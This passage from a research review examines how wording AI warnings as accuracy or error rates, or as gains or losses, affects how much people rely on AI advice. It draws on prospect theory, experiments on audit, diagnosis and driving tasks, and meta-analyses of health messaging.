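Both predictions assume that relying on the AI is the gamble, but some users see working without it as the gamble. A translator may know that fixing a machine draft reliably takes 25 minutes, while a fresh translation is equally likely to go smoothly or run 50 minutes over. These are the figures from the last row of the table with the labels swapped. The translator prefers to start afresh when the outcomes are framed as losses (−31.9 against −38.2) and prefers the machine draft when they are framed as gains (17.0 against 13.2). In this case, the loss frame lowers reliance on the AI because it still encourages risk-taking.

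Research on forecasting gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, which found that each further unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Dietvorst and Bharti argue that people therefore favour riskier methods, such as human judgement, in fields that nobody can predict well, even when those methods often perform worse. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes the same research as evidence that people will put up with some very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones.

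For example, if an algorithm's forecasts always miss by 10 units, and a human's are perfect half of the time and miss by 20 units the other half, both miss by 10 on average. Under the value function, leaving out loss aversion and probability weighting, the algorithm's error counts as 10^0.88, or 7.6, and the human's as half of 20^0.88, or 7.0. The human would seem better until the bad forecasts missed by about 22 units, when the human's average error would be 10% larger than the algorithm's.

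Dietvorst and Bharti's account concerns errors that vary in size. It applies to an AI system that predicts house prices or delivery times, and less directly to an assistant whose answers are either right or wrong. Users might even see an assistant that is usually excellent but occasionally invents a source as similar to the erratic human forecaster in the example, and be drawn to it for the same reason. Predicting a warning's effect therefore requires finding out which option its readers think is more consistent.

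### Choices worded as correct or incorrect

Kamada, Wang and Yuizono (2026) tested how far the older findings generalize. In their first experiment, 91 people made hypothetical investment choices, and the answers to 12 of 13 questions matched earlier results. The experiment also included ten pairs of questions in which one mentioned correct results and the other incorrect results. The answers differed in four pairs.

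Differences of this kind could come from a change in risk preference or from careless reading. Suppose one system is right 90% of the time and another 80%. The better system has the larger printed percentage when the question gives accuracy, but the smaller one (10% against 20%) when it gives error rates. People who skim the question and pick the larger number would choose different systems in the two versions, even if their attitude to risk stayed the same. Misreading is the more likely cause if all the shifts in an experiment go towards the option with the larger percentage. Shifts towards the smaller one would be harder to explain that way. Researchers can also distinguish the two causes by asking participants afterwards which system makes fewer mistakes.

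Kamada and colleagues' second experiment estimated the weighting parameter at 0.751 from 20 people. With that value, a stated 80% receives a weight of about 0.71, compared with 0.61 under Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for gains, so the participants came closer to taking the percentage at face value. Using 0.751 for both gains and losses in the accept-or-check model shrinks the predicted effect of the frame. At a 20% error rate, the longest acceptable check becomes 10.3 minutes for a user who counts losses and 16.3 for one who counts gains, a gap of 6 minutes instead of 11. Twenty people are too few to settle the parameter, but the calculation shows that the predicted effect depends strongly on it.

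### Human help or AI help

Other researchers have changed what people stand to win or lose without changing how the AI is described. Their experiments can show how people treat an AI system once they are thinking in terms of losses, but not whether a written warning would make them think that way.

In *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, Bockstedt and Buckman (2025) let people delegate a decision task to a human or an AI assistant. Participants who earned money for good performance strongly preferred the human, even after seeing that the AI did better. Those who started with a sum of money and lost some of it for poor performance delegated to humans and AI at similar rates. The result held for tasks of differing complexity and for different amounts of money.

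Bockstedt and Buckman attribute the change to greater situational awareness, meaning that people who could lose money paid more attention to the task. This mechanism differs from the reflection effect, since attentive people may use the AI because they notice it performs better, without becoming more willing to take risks. Equal rates of delegation to the AI and to humans also aren't enough to conclude that people used the AI more, since the gap would also close if they delegated less to humans.

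Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the machines*, also found that the preference for AI was especially strong when decisions involved losses, but their participants already preferred delegating to AI over delegating to another person. Candrian and Scherer connect this with social risk, the risk of depending on somebody else, and with the value people place on staying in control. In their third study, making the process transparent increased delegation to humans but not to AI.

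Bizer and colleagues expected a similar result and got the opposite. They gave 200 students at a German university a tedious task, in which the students matched letters to numbers for 50 rounds. Half of the students earned €5, which the researchers handed over in banknotes, and then faced an investment decision that could cost them €3. The other half earned €2 and could win another €3. Everyone therefore ended up with either €2 or €5. Each student chose who would make the investment decision:

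| | Robo-adviser | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending with €5 | 70% | 60% |
| Average final payment | €4.10 | €3.80 |
| Chosen by students facing a loss | 77% | 23% |
| Chosen by students facing a gain | 91% | 9% |

The threat of a loss made students more likely to choose the human adviser, who gave them worse odds than the robo-adviser in both conditions. Prospect theory doesn't explain this. Both advisers offered a gamble over the same two payments, so neither was a sure option. With the theory's 1992 estimates, the robo-adviser's advantage in value is about 2.4 times as large for students facing a loss as for those facing a gain. If that advantage had any effect, fewer students should have chosen the human when they could lose money.

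Bizer and colleagues suggest that people avoid algorithms more when the consequences seem more serious, as two earlier experiments from the same group had found. They also suggest that losing €3 of hard-earned money seems more serious than failing to win it. They conclude that promoters of AI tools should stress what people can gain from using them.

The disagreement between these studies is hard to resolve. The students in the gain condition were already choosing the algorithm 91% of the time, so their reliance could fall much further than it could rise. Bockstedt and Buckman's participants began with a strong preference for humans and so had room to move towards the AI. But losses do not always weaken the preference people start with, since Candrian and Scherer found that they strengthened an existing preference for AI. In another experiment, which Bizer and colleagues attribute to Lin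 and others, the difference between gains and losses affected trust in a human's recommendations but not in a computer's.

In each of these comparisons, the alternative to the AI was another person. An office worker reading a warning under a chat window rarely has a human expert to ask, and is more likely deciding how much effort to put into checking the AI's answer.

### Effort under losses

Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023) measured effort directly in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices with an AI Teammate*. Their 397 participants searched for the best of 576 combinations of two on-screen dials with 24 positions each. They could try as many combinations as they liked and see a score for each before submitting their choice. Each person did two rounds alone and two with an AI helper that took over one of the dials. Scores were positive in the gain condition, where participants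 tried to collect points, and negative in the loss condition, where they tried to lose as few points as possible.

Everybody searched less with the helper, but people in the loss condition cut back much more. They tried 20 fewer combinations over the two rounds than they had alone, compared with 6 fewer in the gain condition. Their total score, adjusted for the difficulty of each search, also fell by 0.19, from a level of around 3.7 across all participants. The fall in the gain condition was 0.03 and not statistically significant. Most of the reduction in searching was in fine-tuning, which meant trying small changes near a good combination.

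This is the closest match to the prediction that losses make people accept AI output with too little checking, and Gurney and colleagues read it as a sign of possible over-reliance. There are other possible explanations. Working alone, people in the loss condition had tried more combinations than the others, so they had more effort to cut. The rounds with the helper always came second, so boredom may have reduced effort, although the only significant drop came when the helper arrived. Participants also knew nothing about how the helper worked. The researchers had deliberately made it simple, and people might have searched longer if they had known how limited it was.

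The experiment also varied the reference point more directly by showing half of the participants the best possible score above the dials. These participants reduced their effort by about 6 combinations when the helper arrived, compared with 19 among those who did not see the score. Only people who were collecting points and knew the best possible score showed no significant reduction. A visible target seems to have kept people searching, presumably because they could see how far they still had to go. However, those who saw the target still scored slightly but significantly worse with the helper than they had alone.

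### Following advice when mistakes cost money

Reduced effort is only indirect evidence of over-reliance. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, recorded whether people followed good and bad advice. Crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI prediction and then gave a final answer. The researchers picked the reviews so that about half of the predictions were wrong. Of the 85 people whose data they kept, 40 received flat pay. The other 45 could lose 80 cents of a $2 bonus with every mistake on one set of reviews, and 10 cents of a $1 bonus with every mistake on the other.

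The study measured how often people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice, where a higher score means less under-reliance. It also measured how often people whose first answer was right kept it despite wrong advice, where a higher score means less over-reliance. When a mistake cost 80 cents, people switched to correct advice more often than those on flat pay and resisted wrong advice about as well. When a mistake cost 10 cents, they resisted wrong advice less well than those on flat pay and did not switch to correct advice significantly more often.

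A small threatened loss went with more over-reliance, and a larger one with less under-reliance. Haduong and Smith point out that people could get every review in the small-loss set wrong and still keep some of the bonus, so they had little reason to be careful. But the differences were tiny. The rank correlation for the improved use of correct advice was 0.023, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. Final accuracy was 48% to 49% in all conditions, about the same as guessing.

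In a second experiment, 76 people did the same task with explanations highlighting the words that had influenced the AI's prediction. The advantage of the larger loss was no longer significant. People who could lose 10 cents per mistake were again worse at resisting wrong advice than people on flat pay. Haduong and Smith suspect that the explanations were too persuasive.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of the frame, because no group could earn the same bonus as a gain. For people on flat pay, earnings didn't depend on their answers, so any difference might come entirely from having money at stake rather than from describing it as a loss. A third group, earning 80 cents for each correct answer up to a similar limit, would have helped separate these two explanations.

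*The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames* (2025) compares gains with losses, though it doesn't describe its adviser as an AI. Students in China repeatedly chose between a green and a blue card while an adviser, right 60% of the time, told them what to expect from one of the cards. Nineteen students earned a reward for a correct choice and lost nothing for a wrong one, while another 20 earned nothing for a correct choice and incurred a loss for a wrong one. These group sizes are from the description of the methods, but the abstract gives a sample of 74. The students who faced losses followed the advice more often, but their choices were no more accurate.

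The reflection effect would not predict this result, since neither card was a safe option. If anything, following an adviser who is usually right was the cautious choice. The result better fits the idea that people facing a loss look for help. If so, a loss frame could increase people's reliance on an AI system they regard as competent without making them more willing to take risks.

The same experiment varied the wording of the advice. Positive advice named the card to choose and its good result, while negative advice named the other card and its bad result, so the students had to work out which card to pick. Among students playing for rewards, choices agreed with positive advice 14 percentage points more often than with negative advice. Among those facing losses, the gap was under one point. In a computer model of how the students combined advice with their own experience, negative advice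 had slightly more weight in the loss condition, but the students' actual choices showed no such difference.

One explanation is that a message persuades better when its tone matches people's concern, whether winning something or avoiding a loss. Another is that negative advice takes an extra step to understand, and students with something to lose put more effort into understanding it. In both explanations, the effect of a negative sentence depends on whether readers already have a loss in mind. An accountant about to file a tax return may therefore respond differently to a warning than a student looking for gift ideas.

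## Stating how often the system is wrong: accuracy figures against error figures

The simplest informative warning is a single figure, such as "80% of the recommendations are correct" or "20% of the recommendations are wrong". An error figure should lower readers' opinion of the system, but it might not change what they do.

Researchers give two groups the same task and the same system, tell one group how often the system is right and the other how often it is wrong, and compare how people rate the system or how often they follow it. A third group that reads no figure makes the comparison much more useful, because without it, a difference between the first two groups could mean that the error figure put people off or that the accuracy figure reassured them. Six of the eight experiments that compare the frames used 80% accuracy and 20% error, so they provide little evidence about systems that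 are wrong once in a hundred times.

### Audit students and a fallible aid

Lacson, Wiegmann and Madhavan ran an early version of this comparison in 2005. Their participants looked for a signal letter among other letters, using a diagnostic aid that the researchers described as either 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Vicente and Matute (2026) report in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that the wording influenced how people used the aid.

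Septiari and Goedono (2019), in *Does Attribute Framing Exist in Audit Decision Aid?*, asked 56 accounting undergraduates in Indonesia to play auditors estimating how much money a company's customers would fail to pay. Management had estimated 600,000 rupiah, while past records pointed to about 700,000. After making a first estimate, the students learned that their firm's software recommended 750,000. Half read that the software was correct in 8 cases out of 10, and half that it was incorrect in 2 out of 10. The students could then revise their estimates.

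Septiari and Goedono measured reliance as the share of the distance to the software's figure that a student moved:

reliance = (final estimate − first estimate) / (recommended figure − first estimate)

A student who started at 700,000 rupiah and finished at 725,000 would score 0.5. The average score was 0.33 in the accuracy frame and 0.18 in the error frame. For a student starting at 700,000, these averages correspond to moves of 16,500 and 9,000 rupiah, respectively. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but its estimated size is rough because each group had only 28 students. The published averages and standard deviations are compatible with a true difference between about 0.02 and 0.28.

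It is hard to say which group did better. The records supported a lower figure than the software recommended, so students who moved towards its recommendation moved away from the evidence. But the software was right four times in five, so perhaps students should have moved more than a fifth of the way towards its recommendation, in which case the error frame caused under-reliance.

The gap was larger in a second experiment with the same audit case, which Septiari and Goedono (2020) describe in *Impact of Warning Messages on the Reliance Level on Decision Aids*. This time there were 78 participants, 13 of them from a professional accounting programme. Some saw only the performance figure. Others also read a warning before their final estimate, and this warning concerned framing rather than the software's errors. The weaker version pointed out that different descriptions of information can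 bias a judgement. The stronger one pointed out that the description of this software's reliability was positive, or negative, and might affect the reader's choice. Average reliance was as follows:

| | Accuracy frame | Error frame |
|---|---|---|
| No warning about framing | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Weaker warning | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Stronger warning | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Either warning lowered the accuracy group's reliance to roughly the level of the error group, whose reliance barely changed. The accuracy figure may have inflated people's reliance, which the warning then corrected. However, a message that begins with "Warning!" may make people more cautious about anything on the page, and the error group had little room to become more cautious.

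Septiari and Goedono also excluded 26 of the 104 participants, a quarter of the sample, for failing questions about whether they had understood the scenario and the messages. They found no difference between these people and the rest, but excluding so many can still unbalance groups of 12 to 14.

The second version of the audit case also raised the stakes. Participants read that if the accounts contained a serious misstatement, their firm had a 95% chance of being sued and, if sued, a 90% chance of losing. That might explain why the frame had a larger effect than in 2019. Septiari and Goedono obtained consistent results from another 30 students without the legal threat, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected in such a small sample.

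### A disputed result from 2020

In Kim and Song's *The effect of message framing and timing* (2020), participants solved a problem with an AI system's help. Some read a positive statement of its performance, some read a negative one, and some read no figure. The message came either before or after they made a decision.

Later researchers disagree about what Kim and Song found. Hunsicker and colleagues write that people accepted the AI's suggestions more often after the positive wording than after the negative one. Vicente and Matute write that Kim and Song found no difference.

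The original abstract doesn't settle the dispute. Kim and Song report there that people accepted the AI's suggestion more, and thought it more reasonable, when they had read nothing about its performance than when they had read either statement. They don't mention a difference between the positive and negative versions. In a paper about framing, they probably would have mentioned one if they had found it, which makes Vicente and Matute's account somewhat more likely. Still, an omission is weak evidence, and it is safer to use the study only to compare giving a figure with giving none.

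A second experiment more clearly supports the view that the frame made no difference. In *Communicating the Limitations of AI*, Kim and Song (2023) asked 120 people to choose items for surviving in a desert, using an AI system's choice as a guide. The messages gave the system an 80% accuracy rate, a 20% error rate or no rate. People trusted the AI more when they had read no rate, and also when the decision was not their own. As Vicente and Matute describe the results, there was again no difference between the two frames.

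### Opinions and choices

Hunsicker and colleagues asked people to choose among three AI systems on behalf of an organisation in medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice, and then to rate the system they chose. Participants saw either accuracy rates of 75%, 85% and 95% or error rates of 25%, 15% and 5%. Those who saw accuracy rates trusted their chosen system 0.18 points more on a five-point scale. They also rated it 0.17 points more competent, after allowing for which system they had chosen. These effects are small, with the frame accounting for about 1% of the variation in trust.

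Wording could also be expected to affect which system people chose, because the best system's advantage looks much larger in error rates. Between the least and most accurate systems, accuracy rises by about a quarter, from 75% to 95%, while the error rate falls by four-fifths, from 25% to 5%. As the researchers had predicted, participants who read error rates leaned towards the more accurate systems, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The odds of choosing greater accuracy were 19% lower for those who read accuracy rates, and the data are compatible with anything from 42% lower to 14% higher, so it remains unclear whether the wording affects such choices. The participants also never saw any output from the systems, so the experiment measured how people select an AI system rather than how they rely on one.

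In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) recorded how much 30 participants relied on a self-driving car's system during a simulated drive. As the car approached a junction in fog, the system reported whether it had detected an obstacle and suggested braking or going straight on. Participants had seven seconds to follow the suggestion or override it. They were split into three groups of ten, for which the system was right 100%, 75% and 50% of the time.

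Before each of 16 drives, participants saw a sentence for five seconds that described the system's chance of success or failure without a percentage. The 75% group, for example, saw either "a relatively high chance" of success or "a relatively low chance" of failure. Each person saw both versions several times, supposedly for systems from different suppliers. The framing had no significant effect on how often people followed the system's suggestion. Average trust was higher after the negative wording (3.56 out of 5) than after the positive wording (3.47), the reverse of the usual pattern, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.092).

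The wording had little chance to affect reliance in this task, because people could see the junction for themselves and evidently judged each suggestion on its merits. They followed the suggestions in 100%, 76% and 52% of drives, almost exactly as often as the suggestions were right, and 98% of all drives ended successfully. The negative sentences were also milder than a bare error rate. "A relatively low chance of failure" describes the risk as low, whereas "20% of its answers are wrong" leaves readers to decide whether 20% is low.

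Stronger warnings may reduce over-reliance even when a change of frame does not. Kunar (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, studied people searching mammograms for cancer with software that can mislead them. Framing had no effect in the first experiment. In the second, a stronger warning and instructions about the drawbacks of using the software reduced over-reliance, and a third experiment with fewer cancers to find produced a similar result. The later experiments changed the strength and content of the message, so they do not show that an error figure works better than an equivalent accuracy figure.

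### A simulated diagnosis with a biased assistant

The first of Vicente and Matute's three experiments is the most detailed test of whether the frame changes how often people follow wrong advice. The 175 participants were Spanish-speaking university students with an average age of 18.5. They imagined they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from tissue samples, each containing both dark and light cells. For some students, a majority of dark cells meant the patient had the disease, and for the others it meant the patient was healthy. The students first practised until they could apply the rule.

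They then read a short description of an AI system that offered recommendations to help doctors classify samples. One group read only this description. The second group also read that it was "important to note" that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and the third group that 80% were correct.

In the main task, the students classified 60 samples, each with the AI's recommendation above it. The AI was right about 50 samples and wrong about the other ten, which were all the samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells. A careful observer could notice this pattern. The AI's true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded to 20%. They kept the AI's errors out of the first ten samples so that an early mistake would not spoil the students' impression of it.

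The researchers then told the students that the AI was disconnected and gave them 25 more samples to classify alone. Five were of the type that the AI had always got wrong, to test whether the students had adopted its mistake. Another five had equal numbers of dark and light cells, and so no correct answer, to test whether the students would extend the AI's mistake to new cases.

| | Error frame (64 people) | Accuracy frame (52) | No figure (59) |
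|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on misleading samples, with the AI | 13% | 20% | 29% |
| Wrong answers on the same type, without the AI | 7% | 13% | 19% |
| Wrong answers on 60% dark samples, with correct AI advice | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| Evenly mixed samples classified in line with the AI's mistake | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| Average guess at the AI's error rate | 27% | 35% | 22% |

The samples with 60% dark cells are a useful comparison because they were about as hard to judge by eye as the misleading ones. Students who saw no figure made 24 percentage points more mistakes when the AI misled them than when it gave correct advice on these samples. The difference was 14 points for students shown the accuracy figure and 6 points for those shown the error figure.

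### What the tests support

In their abstract, Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of errors reduced people's tendency to follow incorrect suggestions more than emphasising accuracy did. The averages are consistent with that conclusion, but the statistical tests do not establish a difference between the two frames.

For the main analysis, the researchers divided the misleading samples into three blocks of five, two with the AI and one without it. The only significant difference between groups was in the second block, where the error-frame group made fewer mistakes than the group with no figure (p = 0.022). In that block, the accuracy-frame group did not differ significantly from the group with no figure (p = 0.262) or from the error-frame group (p = 0.997).

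The p value of 0.997 for the difference between the frames mostly reflects a strict correction for comparing many pairs of averages, so it doesn't prove that the frames were equivalent. Without the correction, the test statistics correspond to p values of about 0.4 for that difference and about 0.015 for the difference between the accuracy frame and no figure. By this more lenient standard, both figures reduced mistakes in the second block, but there is still no clear difference between the frames.

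The result is similarly uncertain across all ten misleading samples with the AI, where the gap of 7 percentage points between the frames has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5 to 19 points, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The error frame may have prevented many mistakes, or the accuracy frame may have been slightly better. The accuracy-frame average lay between the other two, and the experiment was too small to separate it from either. The fact that only the error frame differed significantly from no figure therefore doesn't show that it beats the accuracy frame.

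The evidence that the error frame stopped students from adopting the AI's mistake is weaker still. After the AI was removed, the three groups did not differ significantly on the samples it had always got wrong (p = 0.129) or on the evenly mixed ones (p = 0.395). In the other two experiments, a general warning gave some protection, but it included no figure, so those results don't help in choosing between an accuracy figure and an error figure.

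Students who had read no figure made more mistakes in the second block than in the first, then fewer once the AI was removed. The two groups that had read a figure changed little. A figure may therefore keep reliance from growing during use, although an experiment of 60 samples can't show whether this effect lasts for weeks.

The AI's mistakes were either false alarms or missed cases, depending on which colour meant disease. In an unplanned comparison, students followed the false alarms more often (p = 0.003), perhaps because missing a disease seemed worse to them. This difference was clearer than those between the groups given different information about the AI, which were not significant over the whole assisted phase in the same analysis (p = 0.068). The second experiment tested for an effect of the type of mistake and found none, so the original difference may have been chance.

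A good warning should also leave people willing to accept correct advice. Neither figure appeared to harm performance when the AI was right, but this task could hardly have revealed such harm, because most samples were so easy that students who ignored the AI would have reached the same answer alone. Under-reliance leads to mistakes only when people's own judgement is worse than the system's, as it might be for a junior doctor reading a difficult scan.

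### Why the accuracy frame produced higher guesses

The students' guesses at the AI's error rate don't fit the idea that an error figure works by making a system seem less accurate. Those who had read "80% correct" guessed that the AI was wrong 35% of the time, while those who had read "20% wrong" guessed 27%. The group given no figure guessed 22%, the closest to the true rate, yet it followed the bad advice most often.

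Probability weighting is one possible explanation. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, an 80% chance of a good outcome has a weight of 0.61, leaving 0.39 for all other outcomes. A 20% chance of a bad outcome has a weight of 0.26. If people treated these weights as beliefs, "80% correct" would suggest an error rate of 39% and "20% wrong" would suggest 26%, not far from the actual guesses. But decision weights describe how much a probability counts in a choice, not how likely people think an event is. The students had also seen 60 of the AI's recommendations before they guessed.

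A simpler explanation is that some students confused the two rates. They had to enter the percentage of recommendations that were wrong, and those in the accuracy frame had the number 80 in mind. Suppose 8 of the 52 entered 80 by mistake, while the others guessed much as the error-frame group did. The average would be about 35% and the standard deviation about 23 points, close to the published 35% and 23.5 points. The standard deviation in the error-frame group was only 14.1 points. The match doesn't prove this happened, but if it did, the individual answers would include a cluster around 80.

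The guesses can't be used to tell whether associations or information leakage is the explanation either, because Vicente and Matute asked about the AI that the students had just seen at work, not about what error rate is normal.

### Does giving any figure matter more than its frame?

Three experiments compared showing people a figure with showing them none, and in all three the figure made people more sceptical. People accepted fewer suggestions in Kim and Song's 2020 study and reported less trust in the 2023 study. In Vicente and Matute's study, the two groups that read a figure gave 16% wrong answers on the misleading samples when combined, compared with 29% in the group that read none, a difference of 13 points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 24). The evidence that a figure of 80% or 20% reduces reliance is therefore stronger than the evidence that the choice between them matters,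 although the frame could still have a modest effect.

Hunsicker and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people expect automated systems to be nearly perfect. To someone who expects this, "80% correct" is bad news despite its positive wording, because it implies that one recommendation in five is wrong. Accuracy figures and error figures both correct the same mistaken belief, which would explain why they produce similar results. A company that leaves out the figure also influences its users, because it leaves that belief uncorrected.

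The sentence itself may also prompt caution, whatever number it contains. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, the words "it is important to note" came before both figures, and the group with no figure read nothing comparable. Testing a much better figure, such as "99% correct", could separate the two explanations. This figure should hardly reduce reliance, and might increase it, if figures work by correcting expectations, but reliance should still fall if any sentence about performance makes people more careful. Another group could read an equally prominent sentence about some other aspect of the AI, to show whether emphasis alone has an effect.

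Older research suggests that performance information doesn't always make people more sceptical. Li and colleagues cite studies by Groom and others and by Wang and others in which people rated automation more highly after reading a description of its reliability. Such results make sense if people start out doubtful. Publishing a good performance figure for a new hospital scanner might lead staff who distrust it to rely on it more, but could make enthusiastic staff more careful.

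Lower acceptance also doesn't show that people became better at judging advice, since they may be rejecting good suggestions along with bad ones. In Vicente and Matute's task, people could spot a wrong recommendation by looking at the cells. A user who can't check an answer has only the average figure, which doesn't show which answers are wrong. "20% wrong" was an especially poor guide to an AI that was always wrong about one type of sample and always right about the rest.

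### Attitudes and behaviour side by side

The clearest evidence that the frame changes behaviour comes from the audit experiments, where 84 people saw one of the figures without a warning about framing. They made a single estimate and couldn't find out whether the software was right, whereas people in the driving and diagnosis tasks could judge each recommendation by eye. The frame may matter more when users have little other information. The desert task is evidence against this idea, because people had no obvious way to check the AI's choices, yet the frames made no difference to trust. However, that result concerns trust rather than behaviour. A direct test would use the same advice-taking task with and without a way to check the advice.

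| Experiment | People and task | Attitudes and beliefs | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacson and colleagues, 2005 | Letter search with a diagnostic aid | – | The frame affected use of the aid |
| Septiari and Goedono, 2019 | 56 students, audit estimate | – | More reliance in the accuracy frame (0.33 against 0.18) |
| Septiari and Goedono, 2020 | 28 people without a warning about framing, audit estimate | – | More reliance in the accuracy frame (0.42 against 0.13) |
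| Kim and Song, 2020 | Problem-solving with AI | Suggestions seemed more reasonable with no figure | More acceptance with no figure; later papers disagree about the frames |
| Kim and Song, 2023 | 120 people, desert survival | More trust with no figure; no difference between frames | – |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 30 people, driving simulator, wording without percentages | No significant effect on trust | No significant effect on following suggestions |
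| Hunsicker and colleagues, 2025 | 468 people, choice among three systems | Slightly more trust and higher perceived competence in the accuracy frame | No significant effect on which system people chose |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026 | 175 students, simulated diagnosis | Higher guessed error rate in the accuracy frame (35% against 27%) | Fewer mistakes with the error figure than with no figure in one block; no significant difference between frames |

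## Naming what the user stands to gain or lose

Users who see only a performance figure learn how often a system is wrong but must decide for themselves what to do about it. A goal-framed warning gives them a reason to check, such as "Check this answer to protect your work" or "If you don't check this answer, you may lose your work". Health researchers have compared such pairs of messages since the 1980s, mostly to encourage screening or disease prevention. Their results give a rough idea of how much the choice between gain and loss wording could matter for AI warnings.

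### Four wordings of one consequence

A warning can name a good outcome or a bad one, and can link it to checking or to not checking. O'Keefe and Jensen (2009), in *The Relative Persuasiveness of Gain-Framed and Loss-Framed Messages*, describe the four resulting combinations. Suppose an AI assistant has written code for an online shop, and running a test would catch most faults:

| | Good outcome named | Bad outcome named |
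|---|---|---|
| Gain-framed | Benefit obtained: "If you test this code, your site is more likely to stay online." | Loss avoided: "If you test this code, your site is less likely to go down." |
| Loss-framed | Benefit forgone: "If you don't test this code, your site is less likely to stay online." | Loss suffered: "If you don't test this code, your site is more likely to go down." |

The frame depends on whether the sentence describes acting or failing to act, so "Check this answer to avoid losing your work" is gain-framed even though it mentions a loss. A company that tests the top left sentence against the bottom right one changes both the frame and the outcome named.

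Whether a message names a good or a bad outcome seems to matter little. O'Keefe and Jensen found no sign that it changed the relative success of gain and loss frames, though only five to ten of the message pairs they reviewed fell into each category. One experiment in their review, by Xiaoli Nan, tested all four combinations of frame and outcome. The gain-framed messages did slightly better in every comparison, but with fewer than 70 people in each, none of the differences was clearly more than chance.

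### Screening and sunscreen

In 1997 Alexander Rothman and Peter Salovey used prospect theory to predict that loss-framed messages would work better for encouraging people to detect disease, and gain-framed messages for encouraging them to prevent it. Having a mammogram can feel risky because it may reveal cancer. If thinking about losses makes people readier to take risks, a loss-framed message should persuade more women to have one. Putting on sunscreen feels safe, so a gain-framed message should work better. Detweiler, Bedell and colleagues (1999), in *Message framing and sunscreen use*, tested the prediction for prevention with two gain-framed and two loss-framed messages, and found that the gain-framed ones motivated beach-goers to use sunscreen.

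The prediction about detecting disease is more relevant to AI, since a user who checks an answer is also looking for a problem that may not be there. O'Keefe and Jensen combined 53 comparisons of loss-framed and gain-framed messages about detecting disease, with 9,145 participants. Loss-framed messages were more persuasive, but only slightly (r = 0.039, 95% CI 0.007 to 0.072).

The idea that loss frames have a large advantage comes in large part from a 1987 study of breast self-examination by Beth Meyerowitz and Shelly Chaiken, which found a much stronger effect than most later research did. Small samples probably explain part of this difference. The four comparisons with the largest advantages for loss frames averaged fewer than 50 participants, and the other 49 averaged 183.

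Breast cancer was also the only topic on which loss frames had a statistically significant advantage, with a correlation of 0.056. For the other 36 comparisons combined, the correlation was 0.029 and could be due to chance. But the two correlations did not differ significantly, so O'Keefe and Jensen warn against looking for something special about breast cancer. A very small effect across all kinds of screening would fit the data just as well.

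An average this close to zero can result from larger effects in opposite directions, and the results varied more than chance would explain. In one study of products for detecting dental problems, the loss-framed message did better for a gum (a correlation of 0.25) and the gain-framed message did better for strips (0.44), with 66 people in each comparison. A writer who tests a single pair of warnings could easily get a result that doesn't hold for other pairs.

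The evidence on prevention favours gain frames, again by a small margin. A 2012 meta-analysis of 94 published studies, which analysed behaviour separately from attitudes and intentions, found that gain-framed messages encouraged preventive behaviour more than loss-framed ones, with a correlation of 0.075 after a published correction. They had no advantage in changing attitudes. Vaccination is an exception. *The relative persuasiveness of gain- and loss-framed messages for promoting vaccination* (2012) reports no significant difference between the frames across 32 comparisons with 11,814 people. According to *Optimising the European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition, to increase awareness* (2026), the overall evidence is still uncertain.

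### Does prospect theory predict this?

The results may be weak because the hypothesis doesn't follow from prospect theory. In *Does perceived risk influence the effects of message framing?*, Van 't Riet, Cox and colleagues (2014) ran six studies to test whether the better frame depends on how risky people think the recommended action is, and none supported the idea. In a review with the same main title, Van 't Riet, Cox and colleagues (2016) concluded that the hypothesis has "severe theoretical flaws" and that the evidence for it is weak and inconsistent.

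A message about mammograms describes the consequences of having one or of not having one. It doesn't offer a choice between a sure option and a gamble, as the disease problem does. It is also unclear which choice is the risky one, since having a mammogram risks bad news and skipping it risks an undetected tumour. If a woman sees skipping it as the gamble, a loss frame should make her less likely to go.

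*A triple test for behavioral economics models and public health policy* (2017) applies prospect theory to screening in a simple model. Under a loss frame, a person goes for the test if:

w(p) × [(v(x) + kₓ) / (1 + δ) − v(d) − k_d] > z

Here w(p) is the weight of the chance of illness, v(x) is the value of the health at stake and v(d) is how much the bad news would hurt. Loss aversion gives extra weight kₓ to v(x) and k_d to v(d). The discount rate δ makes the future count for less, and z is the cost of the test. Loss aversion encourages testing by making the illness seem worse, but it also discourages testing by making the bad news seem worse. According to the paper, a loss frame could encourage detection more or less than a gain frame, depending on the person.

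Bad news matters less when people check an AI system's output than when they are screened for cancer. Finding a wrong formula in a draft is annoying, but it is rarely as bad as finding a tumour, and the user can usually correct the formula within minutes. Because v(d) and k_d are close to zero, the main drawback of checking is the time it takes.

In the accept-or-check model, a user who faces a 20% chance of a 50-minute repair and counts all time as a loss would spend up to 10.7 minutes checking, however loss-averse they are. But a goal-framed warning usually mentions only what the user would lose from an error. If users count the 50 minutes as a loss but the checking time only as a forgone gain, loss aversion applies only to the error, and they would spend up to about 27 minutes checking. That is more than the 21.6 minutes for someone who counts everything as gains.

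A loss-framed warning can therefore encourage checking, even though loss framing makes people gamble in the disease problem, as long as the warning doesn't also present the time spent checking as a loss.

### What the health results imply for AI

If checking an AI system's output works like screening, the best guess is that loss frames have an advantage of about 0.04. A correlation is hard to picture, but for two groups of equal size it converts into a difference between percentages:

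difference = 2r × √(q(1 − q))

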